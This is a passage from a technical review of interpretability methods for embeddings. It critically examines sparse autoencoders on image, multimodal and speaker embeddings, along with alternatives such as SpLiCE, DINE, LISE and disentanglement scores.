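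The minimum score depends on k, the number of latents active for each image. Two images that share only one active latent score 1/19, or 0.05, when k = 10 and 1/127, or 0.008, when k = 64. Filus and Pokuciński found clearly higher scores for TopK SAEs with k = 10 than for those with larger k, but some of that difference would appear even if the latents were equally readable. Near-duplicate latents that are always active together would also raise the score. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for them with the variance of the embeddings within each latent's set of images, but that makes the evaluation depend on an encoder again.

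TMS and MS mostly rank the latents in an SAE similarly. Their rank correlation was above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 DINOv3 SAEs, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker correlations in CLIP to anisotropy. A common direction can't explain them, though, because it changes MS to MS′ = c + (1 − c) · MS, which leaves the order of the latents unchanged. Sparsity looks like a better explanation. For CLIP, the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.54 at k = 10 but between 0.78 and 0.90 at k = 64, about as high as for DINOv3.

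When MS and TMS disagree, TMS is sometimes more sensible. One DINOv3 latent had islands and musical instruments among its top images, and another had animals, textures, boats and food. Both had an MS of about 0.3, with the second slightly higher, but the first had a TMS of 0.12 and the second 0.05.

They also trained a classifier on the latents to recognise 100 kinds of object, set the latents with the largest weights for one class to zero, and measured how much accuracy fell for that class. When they removed four latents, the fall in accuracy across the CLIP SAEs correlated at 0.86 with average TMS and 0.65 with average MS. The two correlations were about equal for DINOv3, while for BLIP2 the correlation was higher with MS (0.75) than with TMS (0.62). This is evidence against anisotropy as the explanation, since BLIP2 is also fairly anisotropic. All these correlations may partly reflect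 k, because removing four latents matters more when only ten are active.

### Adding a penalty to TopK

Since lower k gives higher scores but worse reconstructions, it would be useful to make latents more selective without changing k. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tried this with two penalties on a TopK SAE's activations before it selects the k largest. The first is the sum of the activations that TopK will discard, which the reconstruction error doesn't restrain. The second is the L1 norm of all the activations divided by their L2 norm. This ratio is 1 for activations of (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Doubling every activation doesn't change the ratio, so this penalty avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

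Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one image in the batch. Otherwise the penalties would push unused latents towards zero, with nothing to push them back. In one CLIP experiment, removing this restriction raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

SAEs were trained on CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer trained to classify images, with three seeds each. These are the results on ImageNet at k = 32 for plain TopK and TopK with the first penalty. A latent's purity is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them.

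| Model | MS, plain | MS, penalty | Purity, plain | Purity, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Classifier | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Explained variance was almost unchanged. The second penalty gave smaller gains on both measures but concentrated information in fewer latents. For CLIP at k = 64, a classifier restricted to each image's few strongest latents was considerably more accurate with this penalty, although accuracy with all 64 latents stayed the same.

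Jacquier and colleagues used each model to judge its own SAEs, so the scores aren't comparable between rows. The two scores within a row do have the same floor. They also chose the strength of each penalty to maximise MS on validation data. Purity is the more important check because it comes from human labels and they didn't tune for it.

However, purity depends partly on how often a latent is active. At k = 32, the average latent is active on about 195 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and each class has only 50. A latent active on 195 images can't have a purity above 0.26, even if it responds to every image of one class. Average purity can exceed that only because some latents are active much less often, so a penalty could raise it just by making activity less even. At k = 128, the same limit is 0.06, which accounts for much of the fall in purity at higher k. The gain for the classifier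 is probably too large to come only from less even activity, and Jacquier and colleagues' example latents do respond to a single concept even at their weakest activations. But neither MS nor purity measures sensitivity, so a "parrot" latent could have become purer by no longer responding to half the parrot images.

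## Embedding spaces shared by images, text and sound

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors of the same length in a shared space. CLAP does the same for audio and text. During training, the encoders process a batch of matching pairs. If xᵢ is the embedding of image i and yⱼ that of caption j, both scaled to length 1, CLIP's loss for image i is

−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

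where τ is a learned constant and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. A similar loss applies to each caption. This contrastive training makes each image more similar to its own caption than to the others. We might therefore expect an SAE trained on CLIP to have a latent for dogs that activates on photographs of dogs and on the caption "a dog". In CLAP, a violin latent should activate on recordings of violins and on the word.

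However, the loss depends only on relative similarity. Subtracting 0.3 from every image-caption similarity would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss wouldn't change. Training can therefore leave images and captions in different regions of the space, and in practice there is a modality gap between them (a modality is a kind of input, such as images or text). *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 within each modality, but about zero between images and captions.

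### Latents split by modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on image and caption embeddings from four vision-language models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). They scored each latent by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. The score ranges from 0 for a latent that activates only on captions to 1 for a latent that activates only on images.

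In all four models, the scores cluster at 0 and 1, and the latents with scores near these values account for almost all of the total activation. A photograph and its caption therefore mostly activate different latents, even though the model has learned to match them.

The split seems to recur across training runs. Across five seeds on SigLIP2, the average cosine between matched dictionary directions was 0.92 for the 512 most active latents, which account for about 99 per cent of the activation, but only 0.16 for all 4,096. Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image. This changed how many latents each modality had, but the most active latents stayed similar.

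The split looks milder under a looser measure. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) counts a latent as shared if it activates on at least one image and one caption among 10,000 pairs. In an ordinary TopK SAE trained on CLIP embeddings of the COCO image collection, 5,364 of 8,192 latents were shared, 2,118 activated only on images and 652 only on text. A latent that activates on thousands of photographs and a single caption counts as shared, although its score on the other measure would be close to 1.

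### Why the loss permits this

An SAE's reconstruction loss is the sum of the errors on individual embeddings. It has no term that compares a photograph's latents with its caption's, so an SAE can reconstruct both perfectly even if the two share no active latents.

Sparsity can even favour splitting a concept by modality. Suppose the first dimension of a toy embedding measures how much an input is about dogs, and the second is positive for images and negative for text. A photograph of a dog is (0.8, 0.6) and its caption is (0.8, −0.6). A dictionary with separate directions for "dog", "image" and "text" uses two latents for each input, with activations of 0.8 and 0.6. A dictionary with one direction for "photograph of a dog" and another for "caption about a dog" uses only one latent for each input, with an activation of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly, but the split one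 has lower L0 and L1 norms, which is the same reason sparsity favours a single latent for "blue square".

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe another way a latent can become specific to one modality, even if its direction is almost perpendicular to the difference between images and text. Suppose the encoder's direction for "dog" is (1, 0.1). The photograph then scores 0.86 and the caption 0.74. If the latent must score above 0.8 for BatchTopK to keep it, it activates on the photograph but not on the caption.

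To check for such latents, they tested how well each dictionary direction separated images from text. Many directions performed close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although those of the most active latents tended to separate the two well. So a latent that responds only to images may still have a direction that mostly represents what the image shows.

They also introduced a Bridge Score to find pairs of latents that together represent one shared concept. For an image latent and a text latent, the score multiplies their activations on each matching image-text pair, averages the products, and multiplies the average by the cosine between the two dictionary directions. In the toy example, the two dog directions have a cosine of 0.28. If one image-text pair in ten is about dogs, the average product is 0.1 and the score is 0.028. In the real models, an image latent for surfboards was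 linked to a group of text latents for related descriptions. Such links help a reader interpret a split dictionary, but the concept is still spread over several dimensions.

### Group-sparse autoencoders

Kaushik and colleagues argue that the split comes from the training objective, and that it is avoidable. They prove that if matching embeddings have positive dot products and a split dictionary can reconstruct them with K non-negative latents each, then another dictionary gives every pair overlapping codes with at most K + 1 latents each. The proof finds an image direction and a text direction with a positive cosine, then writes the text direction as a multiple of the image direction plus a perpendicular remainder. In the toy example, the caption becomes

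(0.8, −0.6) = 0.28 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.96 × (0.6, −0.8)

so it now activates the photograph's latent at 0.28.

The proof shows that overlapping codes are possible, but not that a compact dictionary of shared concepts exists. The construction can add as many as one new direction for every pair in the data, and the caption then needs two latents instead of one. The proof also does not require the new directions to be meaningful.

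Their practical method trains on matching pairs and adds a penalty to the reconstruction loss. If z is the image's code and w is the caption's, the penalty is

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²), summed over latents

If the image and caption each activate one latent with a value of 1, the penalty is 2 when they activate different latents and 1.41 when they activate the same one. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases.

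The method also gives each modality its own bias, a vector that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding. In the toy example, biases of (0, 0.6) for images and (0, −0.6) for text leave both inputs at (0.8, 0). One shared "dog" latent then has a penalty of 1.13, compared with 1.6 for two duplicates. Without separate biases, the split dictionary would have the lower penalty, at 2 compared with 2.33 for the dictionary of "dog", "image" and "text". The biases may therefore be responsible for much of the improvement. Kaushik and colleagues did not test this by training an SAE with separate biases and no penalty.

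A second version of the method also switches off a random set of latents before the TopK step, using the same set for both members of a pair. This makes the SAE use latents that it otherwise wouldn't, so fewer latents are dead.

The multimodal score (MMS), adapted from the Monosemanticity Score, measures whether a latent has the same meaning in images and text. It is the same kind of weighted average as the original, but it compares each image that activates the latent with each text that does. A latent that is active in only one modality scores zero.

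The experiments used SAEs with 8,192 latents, 32 of them active, trained on CLIP embeddings of captioned web images and CLAP embeddings of captioned music. In both CLIP and CLAP, the group-sparse SAEs had many more latents with high MMS than the ordinary SAE. However, dead latents also score zero, so part of this gain comes from having more live latents. Like the original score, MMS depends on the encoder used to measure similarity.

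Classification without further training tests overlap more directly. The SAE encodes an image and the name of each class, and the predicted class is the one whose code is most similar to the image's. If the codes shared no latents, every similarity would be zero. The scores below are accuracies, except in the last row, which shows the average of one divided by the rank of the correct piece of music in a search.

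| Test | Ordinary SAE | Group penalty | Penalty and masking | Original embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 0.657 | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 0.418 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.687 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.373 | 0.686 |
| CLAP, music genres | 0.376 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| CLAP, instruments | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.339 |
| CLAP, text-to-music search | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

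The group penalty clearly helps, though on ImageNet the codes are still much worse than the original embeddings. Kaushik and colleagues report no repeated runs, but the version with masking also beat the ordinary SAE on ImageNet in all nine combinations of width and k they tried, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Width and k matter about as much as the penalty. An ordinary SAE with a quarter as many latents and k = 64 reached 0.357 on ImageNet, slightly more than the group penalty's 0.354 in the table.

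The gain also depends on the model. On SigLIP2, the ordinary SAE scored 0.918 on CIFAR-10, and the group-sparse versions scored 0.922 and 0.906. The penalty and masking together raised the number of shared latents in this model from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288, but mostly by reducing the number of dead latents from 5,258 to 1,875. The number of latents that responded only to images fell only from 1,590 to 1,346. On CLIP embeddings of COCO, where few latents were dead to begin with, that number fell from 2,118 to 603.

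The split can lead to wrong labels. Kaushik and colleagues named each latent after the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was most similar to its dictionary direction, then looked for the latents that contributed most to a classifier for blonde hair. The names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron" with the ordinary SAE, and "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with the group-sparse one. The ordinary SAE's latents may still have been readable from their top images, since comparing an image-only direction with text embeddings can easily produce the wrong name.

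*Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead makes the embeddings themselves sparse during contrastive training, so the objective that aligns images with text also shapes the sparse dimensions. The resulting features stay multimodal and perform competitively, but they are features of a newly trained model rather than the original CLIP.

### Structured sparse autoencoders

A latent that activates in two modalities may represent a different concept in each. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) studies this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images. Image patches and text tokens pass through the same residual stream, and one SAE with 114,688 latents reconstructs the activations from both.

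Their constraint applies only to the image patches. They divide each image into 20 regions, grouping patches that are close together and that the model's attention links strongly. They then add two penalties to a TopK SAE:

- One discourages a latent from being active in several regions. If a latent is active on four patches of one region, its penalty is 4 before scaling. If two of the patches are in another region, the penalty is 8.
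- The other encourages patches in the same region to use the same latents. Four patches that share one latent have a penalty of 2 before scaling, and four patches with a different latent each have a penalty of 4.

To interpret a latent, they collect ten images and ten texts that activate it. They favour images where the active patches match one of the regions, and mask most of the rest. One model describes each masked image, and another describes the highlighted words in each text. The second model then summarises each set of descriptions in a short phrase and scores how well the two phrases agree, from 0 to 1. The latent counts as consistent if the score is above 0. This threshold is very lenient, because the scoring instructions give "chihuahua" and "malamute" a 0.5.

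At layer 5, the share of consistent latents rose from 29.4 to 33.7 per cent, an increase of 4.3 percentage points. But this is a share of the latents with a description in both modalities, and the constraint made those less common. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all described latents that are consistent:

| Layer | Described in both, ordinary and structured | Consistent among those | Consistent among all described |
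|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2%, 72.1% | 29.4%, 33.7% | 22.7%, 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0%, 48.2% | 32.7%, 36.6% | 25.2%, 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1%, 40.4% | 32.2%, 34.8% | 21.9%, 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6%, 54.9% | 30.8%, 31.9% | 20.2%, 17.5% |

The overall share rises by only 1.6 points at layer 5 and falls at the other three layers. Even if the number of consistent latents at layer 5 had stayed the same, the drop in the number of latents with two descriptions would have raised the reported figure to 31.5 per cent, accounting for about half of the increase.

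With tens of thousands of latents, a 4.3-point difference is too large to be sampling error within one pair of SAEs. Variation between training runs could be much larger, and Liao and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The reported share rose at all four layers, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the structured SAEs used only 180 to 215 latents per input, compared with 256 for the ordinary ones, and a lower L0 may make latents more selective. An ordinary SAE with k = 200 would have been a useful control.

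Consistency is still low despite the increase, and about two thirds of the latents with two descriptions fail even this lenient test. One latent in the structured SAE responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Someone who looked at only the images or only the text would find this latent easy to name.

### A dictionary of named words

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, avoids having to name latents by choosing the names first. Its fixed dictionary contains the CLIP text embeddings of 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from web captions, such as "coffee" and "birthday party". Sparse coding with non-negative weights describes each image using about 5 to 20 of these concepts. Templeton applied the same idea to word vectors, but SpLiCE uses a dictionary of text embeddings to describe images.

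The modality gap would make this fail, because a sum of text directions with positive weights can't easily reach the region where the images are. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the images and the average concept embedding from the dictionary, then rescales the results to length 1. In the toy example, both the photograph and the caption become (1, 0). When Bhalla and colleagues skipped this step, accuracy, reconstruction and agreement with human captions got worse.

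The main advantage is that every dimension has a label without any training or interpretation of examples. The descriptions also preserve much of the information CLIP uses to classify images. With 20 to 35 concepts per image, accuracy was unchanged at 0.96 on the STL10 dataset, and fell from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397 and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC 2007. In a user study with twenty ImageNet images, people found SpLiCE's concepts more relevant and informative than those from two other methods with named concepts. The study did not include SAEs.

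The labels are also useful for examining data. In the "woman" class of the CIFAR-100 dataset, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts, and at least 70 of the 600 images did show women in swimwear or underwear, or partly undressed. Setting the weights for glasses to zero reduced accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, but reduced accuracy at classifying gender only from 0.97 to 0.96.

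SpLiCE loses a lot of detail in return. Its reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings than those from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic information in CLIP, but some of the missing information could be visual concepts that have no short name. The vocabulary does limit SpLiCE in some cases. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers added the class names to the dictionary.

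Labeling a dimension in advance also doesn't guarantee that it tracks the labeled concept. "Doll" was among the top concepts for ImageNet's kimono pictures, although they all show real people. The weight may reflect an association in CLIP's training data rather than anything in the images. Sparsity can also leave a word with no weight when similar words already describe the image. SpLiCE describes curly-coated retrievers mainly with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", so the weight on "dog" could be zero for a picture of a dog, much as absorption can keep a general latent in an SAE from activating.

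## Speaker embeddings

SpLiCE can name its dimensions in advance because CLIP places words in the same space as images, but speaker embeddings come with no such vocabulary. A speaker embedding is a vector that a model computes from a recording to represent who is talking rather than what they say. Training the model to tell thousands of speakers apart gives recordings of the same person similar vectors. Software can then check whether two recordings share a speaker by comparing the cosine similarity of their embeddings with a threshold. Raising the threshold accepts fewer pairs from different speakers but rejects more pairs from the same speaker. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of these two error rates at the threshold where they are equal. Good models have an EER of about 1 or 2 per cent.

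A similarity score alone is hard to defend in court. Researchers at Le Mans Université note that a judge or doctor who relies on a speaker-embedding system has to justify the decision. If the dimensions had names, a forensic expert could point out that both recordings have a creaky voice, for example, and say how unusual that is. A trait's typicality is how common it is among the people who might have made the recording. Suppose a suspect has a trait that is audible in every recording of anyone who has it. If 5 per cent of the other possible speakers have it too, finding it in the disputed recording is 20 times (1/0.05) as likely if the suspect is speaking as if someone else is. If half of them have it, the ratio is only 2.

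In a doctoral thesis at Avignon, Ben-Amor (2024) represented voices by attributes that are either present or absent, and applied the method to forensic recordings. The equal error rate (EER) was about two percentage points higher than with x-vectors, a standard kind of speaker embedding. That is a large increase, given how low the error rate with x-vectors was.

### A sparse autoencoder on voice vectors

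Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, trained SAEs on the 192-dimensional vectors of Titanet, a speaker recognition model. They found a latent for Spanish and another for music, and measured the precision and recall of both. They also reported feature splitting between male and female speakers, and steered embeddings by changing a latent's value.

Neither Spanish nor music is a property of a voice, so a perfect speaker embedding would encode neither. Finding them in an embedding could still help a forensic expert. If two recordings have similar embeddings partly because both contain music, the similarity is weaker evidence that the speaker is the same.

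The rest of the evidence is mostly qualitative. Most of the latents had no obvious meaning, and it is unclear how the SAE represents traits that vary continuously. Pluth and colleagues report no comparison with Titanet's original dimensions or with a random SAE. Random SAEs did fairly well on language models, and a large dictionary offers many chances to find a latent that matches Spanish. The steering results are also harder to interpret than those on Claude or LLaVA, which turn a changed vector into text. Software normally just compares speaker embeddings with each other. Steering can therefore show that a vector has moved towards those of Spanish recordings, but the SAE learned the latent's direction from such vectors.

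### Orthogonal dimensions

Orthogonality is the main alternative to sparsity for voices. One method that uses it comes from research on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. In *DINE*, Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues (2023) started with embeddings that give connected nodes similar vectors, and wanted each dimension to correspond to one community of closely linked nodes.

A dimension can be interpreted by measuring how much it helps to predict each link. The prediction for nodes u and v is the average of the products uᵢvᵢ over all dimensions, and a dimension's utility is how much that average falls without it. If u is (0.9, 0.1) and v is (0.8, 0.2), the products are 0.72 and 0.02, and their average is 0.37. Without the first dimension the average is 0.02, so that dimension has a utility of 0.35. Without the second the average is 0.72, so the second has a utility of −0.35. The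 links for which a dimension has positive utility serve as its explanation.

DINE is an autoencoder whose latents all lie between 0 and 1. Its loss has three parts:

loss = reconstruction + orthogonality + size

The orthogonality term uses one vector per latent, containing the latent's values for every node, scaled by the latent's total. The term is lowest when these vectors are mutually orthogonal and have the same norm. The size term keeps the latents about equally large, because otherwise training could satisfy the constraint by putting everything in a single latent.

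This constraint applies to which inputs activate each latent, not to the angles between dictionary directions, and it is closely related to sparsity. Two latents with the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) across four nodes are orthogonal even though both are active on every node. But if values cannot be negative, their products cannot cancel, so two latents are orthogonal only if no node activates both, as with (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). If fully satisfied, DINE's orthogonality term would therefore leave each input with at most one active latent.

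On graphs, DINE did about as well as SPINE, the sparse autoencoder for word vectors. Piaggesi and colleagues scored each dimension by the F1 between the links it explains and the best-matching community. The average score over five networks was 0.48 for the original embeddings, 0.62 for SPINE and 0.63 for DINE. SPINE scored higher on three of the networks and DINE on two.

### Disentanglement scores

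Communities give graph researchers something to match dimensions against. For voices, researchers use labelled or measured factors such as gender and pitch, and the standard scores are known as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams introduced them in 2018, and *DCI-ES* (2022) restates their definitions:

- Disentanglement is high when each dimension captures only one factor.
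- Completeness is high when a single dimension is enough to capture each factor.
- Informativeness is how accurately a predictor can recover the factor from the whole vector.

The first two need a table of how important each dimension is for each factor. To get completeness, we take one factor and divide its importances by their sum, so that they become shares p₁ to p_D over the D dimensions. Then

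completeness = 1 + Σ p_d log_D p_d

The sum is the negative of the shares' entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. With four dimensions and shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is −0.12 and completeness is 0.88. With four equal shares, completeness is 0. Disentanglement applies the same formula to one dimension's shares over all the factors.

A factor with completeness C over D dimensions is as spread out as one divided equally among D^(1−C) dimensions. For a score of 0.88 over four dimensions, that is about 1.2 dimensions.

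Entropy-based scores can rank dimensions oddly. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that a dimension may get a low score even if it captures one factor well and all the others equally poorly. Suppose there are ten factors, and a dimension has a share of 0.82 for pitch and 0.02 for each of the other nine. Its disentanglement score is 0.62. A dimension with 0.82 for pitch and 0.18 for age scores 0.80, even though it mixes two traits.

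Correlated factors are a more serious problem for voices. Women usually have higher voices than men, so a dimension that perfectly tracks pitch also predicts gender. If those are the only two factors and the dimension is equally important for predicting both, its disentanglement score is 0.

In *Investigating Speaker Embedding Disentanglement on Natural Read Speech*, Kuhlmann, Meise and colleagues (2023) trained variational autoencoders, which push dimensions towards statistical independence, on 256-dimensional speaker embeddings. They compared the resulting dimensions with ten acoustic measurements, including average pitch and the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. In the setting with the best completeness, that score rose from 0.29 for the original embeddings to 0.48, which amounts to spreading each measurement over about 12 dimensions instead of 51. But disentanglement fell from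 0.36 to 0.23, so a typical dimension mixed about six measurements instead of four. One dimension held most of the information about both pitch and the resonances. Kuhlmann and colleagues conclude that their measurements are not the factors that the autoencoder separates.

Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023) found in *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice* that DCI and similar scores can also overstate disentanglement, even on synthetic data whose true factors are known.

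### Sparsity against orthogonality

In a seminar, *Advances in measuring the interpretability of speaker representation spaces*, Saget (2025) described the need for a common way to evaluate interpretability. Several methods are meant to make voice representations interpretable, but each defines interpretability differently. Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026) therefore built a benchmark, presented in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, to compare many models trained with SPINE, DINE and TopK at various levels of sparsity. "Functionally grounded" means that the evaluation uses automatic measures instead of human judges. Some of these measures need no labels, while others compare dimensions with labelled traits. Another measure, typicality, depends on a specific task and helps show which of the others to trust.

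They conclude that sparsity and orthogonality are comparable ways to get interpretable speaker representations, and they recommend MI-DCI because it agrees with typicality. MI-DCI is DCI with importances based on mutual information, which is how much knowing a dimension's value reduces uncertainty about a factor. These conclusions come from the abstract, which gives no figures and doesn't explain how typicality becomes a score, so it is unclear how close the two approaches were.

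The result agrees with what Piaggesi and colleagues found on graphs. But since DINE's latents can't be negative, its orthogonality term also makes them sparser, so the comparison may be between two methods that produce similar codes. A better test of orthogonality would include signed orthogonal dimensions, such as principal components.

The agreement between MI-DCI and typicality is also only between two automatic measures. Researchers at Le Mans had planned human tests since at least 2023, when a JSALT workshop project there, *explainability for diarization*, was meant to include intrusion tests on speech. In 2025, Saget was still working on a protocol for human evaluation.

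Tahon, Tessier and colleagues (2026) do report scores of this kind for a related experiment in *Sparse deepfake detection promotes better disentanglement*. They added a TopK step to the last hidden layer of AASIST, a network that detects synthetic speech. Their factors were the methods used to fake the speech, and they based importances on mutual information. The table shows average completeness over seven of these methods and genuine speech, with four seeds for each model. The last column gives the number of equally important dimensions that would produce each score.

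| Dimensions in the layer | Active at once | Completeness | Equivalent number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | All | 0.02 | 143 |
| 160 | 50 | 0.10 | 95 |
| 320 | All | 0.07 | 218 |
| 320 | 50 | 0.21 | 97 |

TopK clearly concentrates the information. The last column doesn't support Tahon and colleagues' other conclusion, that a larger layer also improves disentanglement. With 50 active dimensions, each factor is spread over about 95 dimensions whatever the layer's size. The score doubles only because it is relative to the total number of dimensions, which is larger.

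Dead dimensions could explain the whole gain. A dimension that is always zero has no mutual information with anything, so a layer with 223 dead dimensions and 97 equally informative ones would also score 0.21. Tahon and colleagues don't report how many dimensions were dead. They show one dimension that carries information about a single faking method, but they say they picked it for its high score. Even in the best case, then, sparsity left most factors far from having their own dimension.

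### A few continuous components

Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for voices. Language has thousands of separate concepts, but earlier studies found only 24 or 44 words that people commonly use to describe voices, such as "dark" and "sweet". Voices also vary by degree, and most are somewhere between dark and bright, with no sharp boundary.

Their method therefore approximates each embedding e as a weighted sum of just 35 directions:

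e ≈ Wc, with every weight in c at least 0

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the columns of W close to perpendicular and of length 1. On x-vectors, the EER rose from 2.30 to 3.08 per cent, which is about a third more errors. On embeddings from ECAPA-TDNN, a newer model, it rose from 1.80 to 2.10 per cent, or about a sixth more. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call the loss negligible. An earlier method that used gender and nationality labels had a much higher EER on x-vectors, 6.70 per cent.

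They then tested the components on listeners. For each component, they ranked 5,994 speakers by weight. A listener heard the three speakers with the highest weights and the three with the lowest, and was told which group was which. The listener then heard two or three new speakers, from the next three at each end of the ranking, and assigned each to a group. Guessing would be right half the time. Each method had 25 listeners.

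| Method | Correct answers | Components above 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| LISE | 83.9% | 32 of 35 |
| Principal components | 59.1% | 4 of 35 |
| Binary attributes | 49.0% | 0 of 35 |

This is the best human evidence about single dimensions of speaker embeddings. The advantage over the other methods is large, but gender may account for a lot of it. Listeners described the five easiest components as "slower-paced female", "deep resonant voice", "young female, rapid tempo", "bright youthful female" and "male, creaky voice". If the speakers with the highest weights on a component are all women and those with the lowest are mostly men, a listener can get every answer right without noticing tempo or brightness. Using speakers of only one gender in each question would have prevented this.

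The test also doesn't show whether the components capture gradual differences, because every voice came from the top six or bottom six of almost 6,000. Each component had only two or three new voices, so a few unusual speakers could change its score considerably.

The baselines had disadvantages as well. A binary attribute can't rank speakers unless its values are averaged over several recordings, so the "top three" may be an arbitrary choice among everyone who has the attribute. Wu and colleagues selected the 35 attributes that mattered most for recognising speakers, which may not be the easiest to hear. They didn't test an SAE, and the argument about gradual variation applies less well to SAEs, because their latents aren't binary.

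Orthogonality can't be what made LISE's components easier to hear, because principal components are orthogonal too. Wu and colleagues credit the non-negative weights, which prevent components from cancelling each other. Those weights also bring in some sparsity. If the columns of W are exactly perpendicular and of length 1, the best non-negative weights are

c = max(0, Wᵀe)

which is a ReLU applied to plain dot products. If a component's dot products are spread evenly around zero, it is inactive for half the speakers. LISE then works like a narrow autoencoder with a mild form of sparsity, and the case for it is mainly a case for fewer, broader latents.

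### Principal components and other axes

Principal components did badly with listeners but well in another experiment. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, studied WavLM, a general speech model trained without labels. They averaged its features over each utterance and computed 50 principal components. The first varies with pitch, gender and some aspects of voice quality. The second varies with loudness and speaking rate, and several later ones each vary with one or two traits.

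The correlations alone are fairly weak evidence. They come from 100 utterances by ten speakers, and for traits that hardly vary within a speaker, these amount to about ten data points. With ten points, an unrelated component has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to explain at least 40 per cent of a trait's variance, so two or three of the 50 components would do so by luck.

The synthesis experiments are more convincing. Janse van Rensburg and colleagues moved an utterance's features along one component and turned the result back into sound. Changing the first component varied average pitch between 100 and 300 Hz, while loudness changed by only 5 decibels. Changing the second varied loudness between 40 and 70 decibels. Some traits, including pitch stability, didn't respond systematically to the components that correlated with them. But the experiments show that an ordinary rotation, with no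 sparsity and no extra dimensions, can isolate at least a few traits well enough to control them.

This may not carry over to speaker embeddings. In *Interpreting the Dimensions of Speaker Embedding Space*, Huckvale analyzed 192-dimensional ECAPA-TDNN embeddings of 10,000 speakers, half of them women, and found that the leading principal components captured little of the variance and behaved differently for men and women. One possible reason is that a model trained to separate speakers has to use many directions, whereas a few strong acoustic properties can dominate WavLM's averages.

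Huckvale instead used UMAP, a non-linear method that arranges points in fewer dimensions while keeping close neighbours together, and found that six dimensions were enough. He then predicted each dimension from age, gender and nine acoustic measurements, such as pitch and estimated vocal tract length. Two were easy to predict, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, and both were strongly related to gender. The other four had correlations between 0.28 and 0.58. Adding accent labels raised the lowest of these to 0.62.

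UMAP is designed only to preserve distances between neighbours, so its six axes are about as arbitrary as those of a word embedding, and it means little that two of them were easy to predict. The overall conclusion, that standard acoustic measurements leave a lot of the variation between speakers unexplained, is more robust. Many dimensions of a speaker embedding may therefore not match any property that already has a name.

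### Whether voices are a special case

IRCAM, the French institute for research on sound and music, notes that there is no agreed set of attributes for describing a voice. This makes it hard to label a latent or compute its DCI scores, but it doesn't by itself make voices a poor fit for sparse methods, because a latent can respond to a single quality that listeners recognise but can't name. The listening test for LISE doesn't require names and would work equally well for SAE latents.

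Voices vary continuously, as brightness and size do in images, and continuous variation is awkward to represent in a sparse code. Every speaker has a pitch, so a latent that is zero for most speakers can't track pitch over its whole range. The SAE would need separate latents for, say, high and low voices, and each would be interpretable but wouldn't measure pitch across all speakers. This may partly explain why a simple trait is spread across several latents. Jacquelin, Garnier and colleagues (2023) describe the same puzzle in a variational autoencoder for speech, where several latent dimensions often share a one-dimensional feature such as pitch.

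The traits of a voice nearly always occur together, which is the strongest reason to expect trouble. Every speaker has a gender, an age and an accent, and anatomy links pitch to the size of the vocal tract. Sparsity therefore favours a single latent for the combination, as with the whale in the toy embedding. In *Interpreting hierarchical organisation of speaker embeddings*, Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026) found that speaker embeddings form nested clusters, some of which match combinations such as "UK and male". An SAE could keep its code sparse by representing that cluster with one latent for British men, leaving no latent for British speakers or for men in general.
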